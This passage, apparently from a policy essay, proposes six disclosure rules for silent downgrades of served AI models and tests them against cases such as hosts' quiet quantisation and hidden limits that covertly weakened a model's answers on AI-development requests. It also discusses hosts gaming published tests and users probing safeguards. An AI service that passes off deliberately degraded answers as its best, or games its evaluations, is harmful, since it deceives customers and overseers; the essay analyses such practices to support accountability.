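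Customers can learn from a changelog when something changed, if they know where to look. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* cover the API and developer tools, while changes to the chat apps and Claude Code are in two other lists. In April 2026 Anthropic added an account on X to explain its product decisions. A changelog also contains only what the company knows about and thinks worth mentioning. Anthropic reports faults on a separate status page, and according to its *Model output quality* (2025), it announced on 12 September 2025, 38 days after the first fault began, that it had found the causes of that summer's problems.

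### Six candidate rules

A stricter system could build on these labels. It would need a fixed list of serving fields: the weights, the precision (of weights, activations and cache), the context limit, the default reasoning effort, the system prompt, the sampling settings, and any other models that may replace the named one. The list leaves out hardware and serving software because they change too often. The six rules below use this list, and their deadlines are suggestions.

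1. Renaming: a seller that changes any listed field gives the model a new version name. A host starts from the model as its maker released it, so a host that has used 4 bits from the first day also needs a different name.
2. Dated notice: the seller tells current customers about every change to a listed field, with its date, the products affected and the expected effect on quality. It does so at least 14 days before a planned change, and within three days of an urgent change or of confirming a fault.
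3. Notice in the answer: if another model writes any part of an answer, or the seller limits an answer because of its subject, the customer or the load on the servers, the answer itself carries a notice. The notice gives the name of the model that wrote it and the general reason.
4. Baseline scores: the maker publishes each release's scores on named tasks, with the settings used and a tolerance. Everyone who sells that release under its name has to stay within the tolerance.
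5. Independent testing: a tester whom the seller does not choose sends questions through ordinary customer accounts, at times the seller doesn't know. The tester compares the answers with those of a reference copy and publishes the result.
6. Remedy: a customer who suffers a material loss without notice, or whose service falls outside the tolerance, can choose between a refund for the affected period, leaving without penalty, and 90 more days with the old version.

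Some companies already follow parts of these rules. Google gives two weeks' notice before changing the model behind its "latest" names, which matches the deadline for planned changes. Anthropic practises a narrow form of renaming by releasing updated weights under a new ID. It has also gone furthest with notices in the answer, by replacing Fable's hidden limits with a visible fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* puts the kind of requests those limits covered in the category "frontier_llm", which includes help with developing competing AI models. After a fallback, the response names the model that answered and marks where one model took over from the other. If a server is overloaded, the customer gets an error instead of a fallback to a weaker model.

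This notice doesn't mark every answer from the weaker model. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic can send the rest of the conversation straight to that model, and those answers have no takeover marker because no model declined the request. They still include the name of the model that wrote them, so a customer's software should check the name instead of looking for the marker. Testing tools have begun to use this information. Inspect, a tool from Britain's AI Security Institute, records which model served each answer (UK AISI's *Fallbacks*).

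### A sample label

A label under these rules could fit on half a page. The model, its maker Lakeside and its host Northgate are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron 2, release of 3 March 2026, configuration 4 |
| Maker and host | Lakeside; Northgate |
| Weights | As released by Lakeside, code 7f3a9c |
| Precision | Weights 8 bits, activations 16 bits, cache 8 bits |
| Context limit | 128,000 tokens |
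| Reasoning effort | Medium, unless the customer changes it |
| System prompt | None |
| Sampling settings | Lakeside's recommended settings |
| Other models that may answer | Heron 2 Mini, only if a safety filter flags the request |
| Lakeside's baseline | Mathematics 80%, valid tool calls 98% |
| Tolerance | Mathematics: 3 points in any month, 1 point over a year. Tool calls: no more than double the errors |
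| Latest change | 3 May 2026: cache cut from 16 to 8 bits, announced 17 April |
| Latest independent test | 20 May 2026: mathematics 79.1%, valid tool calls 97.8% |
| If the service falls short | Refund, exit, or 90 days with the previous configuration |

The tester needs about 1,400 questions to have an 80% chance of catching a 3-point drop in the mathematics score. This assumes Lakeside measured its baseline on so many questions that luck hardly affects it. Comparing two services would take twice as many questions for each. With answers of 1,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, the 1,400-question test costs $14.

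The yearly limit is needed because the monthly limit alone would let Northgate run the model at 77.5% all the time. A mint master could similarly have aimed every batch of coins at the bottom of the "remedy", the deviation his contract allowed. Twelve monthly tests add up to 16,800 questions, and luck typically moves an average over that many by only about 0.3 points, so a service that is always 2.5 points short would be easy to detect by the end of the year.

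### The rules applied to five cases

The table below shows whether each rule would have revealed or remedied five kinds of downgrade. The first is the typical complaint about hosts, and the other four happened at Anthropic.

| Rule | A host's quiet 4-bit version | Bugs of August 2025 | Lower effort default | Instruction to write briefly | Hidden limits in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Yes, if the host is honest | No | Yes | Yes, for older models | No, present from launch |
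| Dated notice | Yes, if the host is honest | Only after discovery | Yes, and Anthropic gave notice | Shows the change but not the harm | No, present from launch |
| Notice in the answer | Only if the host mixes versions | No | No | No | Yes |
| Baseline scores | If a listed task suffers | If enough answers are bad | If the loss exceeds the tolerance | Borderline | No |
| Independent testing | Yes | If enough answers are bad | If the loss exceeds the tolerance | Borderline | Only with the right questions |
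| Remedy | After a test exposes it | After discovery | Most users could restore the old setting | After discovery | Only if the seller kept records |

The first three rules depend on the seller's honesty. A host that now hides its 4-bit weights could label them "16 bits". The label would still help, because a false statement about precision is much easier to punish than silence, but only independent testing can show that the statement is false. Testing works best for open models because the tester can run the published weights as a reference. For a closed model, the maker would have to keep an untouched copy running on secure hardware and let the tester query it, which costs money and ties up chips.

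No notice rule can catch a fault the seller hasn't noticed, and testing may not catch it either. Suppose the requests Anthropic misrouted in August 2025 were answered correctly 60% of the time instead of 80%. (The true loss is unknown.) When the fault affected 0.8% of requests, the average score would have fallen by 0.16 points, and a tester would have needed almost half a million questions to detect it. In the worst hour, when 16% of requests were affected, the average would have fallen by 3.2 points, and a tester could have detected it with about 1,200 questions, but only by sending them all within that hour.

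Checking for a specific symptom can detect a fault better than an average score can. After a fault put Thai words into English answers, Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. It also wrote that it needs continuous user reports as well as its own tests. But users may miss rare faults, because someone who gets one bad answer in a hundred will probably blame the question rather than the model.

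The remedy rule covers unannounced faults because it applies whether or not the seller knew about them. It gives sellers a reason to look for faults, but also a reason to keep quiet about the ones they find. Suppose a fault costs customers $100,000 and the tester has a 30% chance of discovering it. A seller that reports the fault owes $100,000. If a seller that gets caught owes the same amount, one that stays silent can expect to pay only $30,000. Staying silent would be cheaper unless the refund for a concealed fault were above about $333,000, more than three times the refund for a reported one. Somebody would also have to examine the seller's records to determine whether it concealed the fault or didn't know about it.

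The lower effort default in Claude Code is a different kind of problem, because Anthropic announced it and users still objected. Those who kept the new default may have been content with it, or they may never have checked the setting. Goldman later wrote in Fortune that Anthropic had been "quietly rolling out changes" to Claude Code, although a dialog had announced this one. The notice did make the complaints specific, and the company reversed the change. But people who pay for a certain quality don't agree to less by closing a pop-up. Renaming the model in the menu, for example to "Opus 4.6, medium effort", would have kept the change visible. Better still, the company could have applied the new default only to new subscribers and asked existing ones whether they wanted it.

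A dated notice about the instruction to write briefly would have been true but misleading, because Anthropic's tests had shown no loss and it would have said it expected none. The date would still have helped someone whose programs got worse on 16 April, who would have known what to suspect and could have reported it. Renaming wouldn't have helped users of Opus 4.7, which had the instruction from the first day. For them, the useful comparison is between the model's published baseline and its scores inside Claude Code.

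Of the disclosure rules, only one requiring a notice in the answer would have exposed the limits in Fable 5. The limits affected too little traffic to lower an average score, and they were in place from launch. A tester could have found them by asking many questions about building AI systems and comparing the answers with those of Mythos 5, which has the same weights, but the tester would have needed to suspect something already. After reversing its decision, Anthropic accepted the principle behind the rule, saying in a statement reproduced by Willison that users "should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why".

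### Forethought's pledge and system specs

The research organisation Forethought responded to the Fable case with proposals that cover more than model quality. Its *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that a maker can train a model to behave one way and then make it behave differently while it is running. Many makers publish specifications, such as Claude's constitution, of how they want their models to behave. A classifier outside the model could still make an honest model less honest on a sensitive question, or make an impartial one favour a particular company or government.

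According to Forethought, such interventions are much easier to hide than a change in training. A company can switch them on and off quickly and apply them to a small group, such as the supporters of one party, or to a single person. Once a company has the tools, others may press it to use them, as governments have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech.

Forethought makes two main proposals to the companies:

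- A company could pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that degrade or alter answers under certain conditions. It would have to disclose the permitted ones prominently, and not in some section of a system card that nobody knows about. Employees who discovered a breach could then reasonably blow the whistle.
- It could replace its model specification with a system specification, which describes how the whole service behaves. More simply, it could declare that its existing specification applies to the service as well as to the model.

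The pledge covers some cases that the definition of a silent downgrade leaves out. For example, an answer that tilts towards one political party may be as well written and as accurate in its details as before, but the user still has good reason to want to know. However, the pledge covers only interventions that depend on some condition. A 4-bit version that every customer gets would not break it, and neither would the lower effort default or the instruction to write briefly. The pledge also allows a company to disclose a limit prominently once and then not mark the affected answers, so the researcher from the earlier example would still not know which fifth of the bad answers was deliberate.

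A system specification would catch more cases if it included the serving fields. Anthropic's distinction between an unchanged model and a worse product would then have been irrelevant to customers.

Forethought admits that pledges give rather weak protection and expects outside verification to replace them. Anthropic, for example, launched Fable with hidden limits despite its promise never to degrade its models intentionally. A July report by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Anthropic ranked first in the institute's assessment with a C+. Pledges still give employees a written standard to cite and customers a clearer basis for a legal claim.

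### Trade secrets

Sellers could object that a detailed label would help their competitors, because a system prompt can represent months of work and a closed model's precision gives a clue to its costs. But the label can serve most of its purpose without these details. Instead of the system prompt, a seller can publish a code that changes whenever the prompt does, like the code in the entry for Heron 2's weights. OpenAI's fingerprint did this for a whole configuration without revealing anything about it. The maker of a closed model could do the same for precision.

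Hosts of open models have a weaker case for secrecy because the weights are public and many hosts already state their precision on OpenRouter. Lambda and Nebius told Chauvin and colleagues that they couldn't share details of suspected changes. They may have been concerned about contracts or security, but a customer who asks whether the service changed on a certain day isn't asking for technical details.

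The objection is strongest against independent testing of closed models. A closed model's weights are among its maker's most valuable assets, and a copy held by a testing body would attract thieves. The tester should therefore only be able to send questions to the reference copy, not hold it.

### Constant small changes

Engineers adjust a large service all the time, and a new name for every repair would make names useless. How often a new name would be needed depends on how large a change must be to require one. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, about one per endpoint every 14 months. Their threshold was strict, so smaller changes were certainly more frequent, but the larger ones were rare enough for providers to announce each one.

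Chauvin and colleagues want sellers to disclose any systematic change that affects answers, because even a harmless one can make a scientific result impossible to repeat. A seller could meet most of this demand automatically by having its servers attach a code to each answer that changes whenever anything is altered, including software and hardware. Researchers could save the code with their results, and other users could ignore it. Only a change to a listed field would need a written notice and a new configuration number.

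If a seller compares each configuration only with the one before, it can make five one-point cuts in accuracy, each within a 3-point tolerance, and end up 5 points lower. The shilling shrank in much the same way over four centuries. The tolerance therefore has to apply to the total change from the scores at release. A model that drifts beyond it needs a new name rather than another configuration number.

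### Whether anyone reads the notices

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure usually fails because it works only if people notice the information, read it, understand it and use it to decide better. Lawmakers like disclosure because it seems cheap and few people object to it, so notices multiply and compete for attention. They also think most people want advice rather than data.

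*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. At that rate, a notice about reasoning effort on a changelog page would reach almost nobody.

Restaurant hygiene grades are the best-known counterexample. From January 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County had to display the result of their last inspection near the entrance, with an A for at least 90 points out of 100. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to them. Revenue rose 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

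The last of these results has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, 2019) used more years of data and found no clear effect on illness. A salmonella outbreak in southern California had raised the number of cases before the grades began, so the later fall made the grades look effective. The grades may therefore have changed where people ate without making them healthier. Studies of disclosure rules for AI models should likewise measure whether answers improve, as well as whether labels do.

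France has tried a notice much like the dated notice for models. Since July 2024, food shops of more than 400 square metres have had to put up a sign when a manufacturer shrinks a product and its price per kilo or litre rises as a result. If a packet goes from 500 to 450 grams and still costs €3, the price per kilo rises from €6.00 to €6.67. The sign must state the old and new quantities and the increase in price per kilo or litre, here 11%, and stay beside the product for two months. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15,000.

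The French rule requires shops to post a notice where customers choose products, even though the manufacturer shrank the packet. A gateway could likewise be required to tell customers when one of its hosts downgrades a model. But the French rule covers only quantity, so if a manufacturer replaces butter with palm oil and keeps the weight the same, the shop doesn't have to post a notice. This is like checking a coin's weight but not its metal content. A quality notice for AI models is harder to write because models have no listed figure, like the weight on a packet, that would show the loss.

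Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism therefore applies to some of the six rules much more than to others. Long changelogs are the kind of disclosure they expect to fail. A notice in the answer appears only when that answer is affected. If the Fable limits affected 0.03% of every customer's requests, someone who sends 50 a day would see such a notice about once in 67 days. On an API, the reader is often a program, which can check the model's name on every answer, however many there are, and stop if the name is wrong. App users need something closer to a restaurant's letter grade, such as a mark beside the model's name that shows whether it passed its last independent test.

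### Tuning to the published test

In Los Angeles, once scores determined letter grades, an unusual number of restaurants scored at or just above the 90 points needed for an A. Some had probably cleaned up just enough, and some inspectors may have been reluctant to withhold an A over a single point. AI companies would face a similar temptation with published baselines. A maker could train a model on the baseline questions, or a host could recognise those questions and send them to a better copy of the model.

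The tester can publish the kind of task and a few examples but keep the rest of the questions secret. Moonshot did something similar when it released only half of the questions from its test of Kimi K2's hosts. The seller sees each secret question when the tester sends it, so the tester has to replace them regularly with new ones.

Cheap tests that only detect a change are easier to fool than graded tests. Chauvin and colleagues note that a host could store the probabilities for the prompt "x" and keep returning them. Storing them for all possible prompts would take far too much memory, so the tester could switch to longer prompts, which cost more but detected changes slightly better in their trials. They also expect that a host caught doing this would suffer more than one that had only failed to announce an update. That seems right for a host with a reputation to protect, but a reseller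 that plans to close next month would lose little by being caught.

Even an honest seller will improve what the tests measure and neglect the rest. If the label covers only mathematics and tool calls, a seller looking for savings will let quality fall on long documents or in Swahili. The tester can reduce this problem by drawing one or two extra tasks at random each month from a long public list. Northgate would then not know in May whether June's test included Swahili, so it would have to keep the model reasonably good at everything on the list.

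### Safeguards said to need secrecy

Anthropic hid the limits in Fable because it worried about probing and false alarms. Its later practice suggests that a company can address both problems with a visible safeguard. By September 2026, according to Anthropic, the "frontier_llm" filter was among those with low volumes of false alarms. Anthropic also charges for requests that this filter refuses, even if the model has written nothing, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards. The charge for one refusal is small, but it adds up in automated probing, which may take thousands of attempts.

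Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work on machine learning can trigger the filter. When it does, the researcher still pays for the refusal, but knows that the request was refused and can ask another model.

A notice also doesn't have to explain how a filter works. Anthropic's API can return a refusal without a category, so the customer learns that the model declined but not why. For the most dangerous subjects, a rule could allow sellers to give only this minimal notice, but it should not allow them to pass off a deliberately weakened answer as the model's best.
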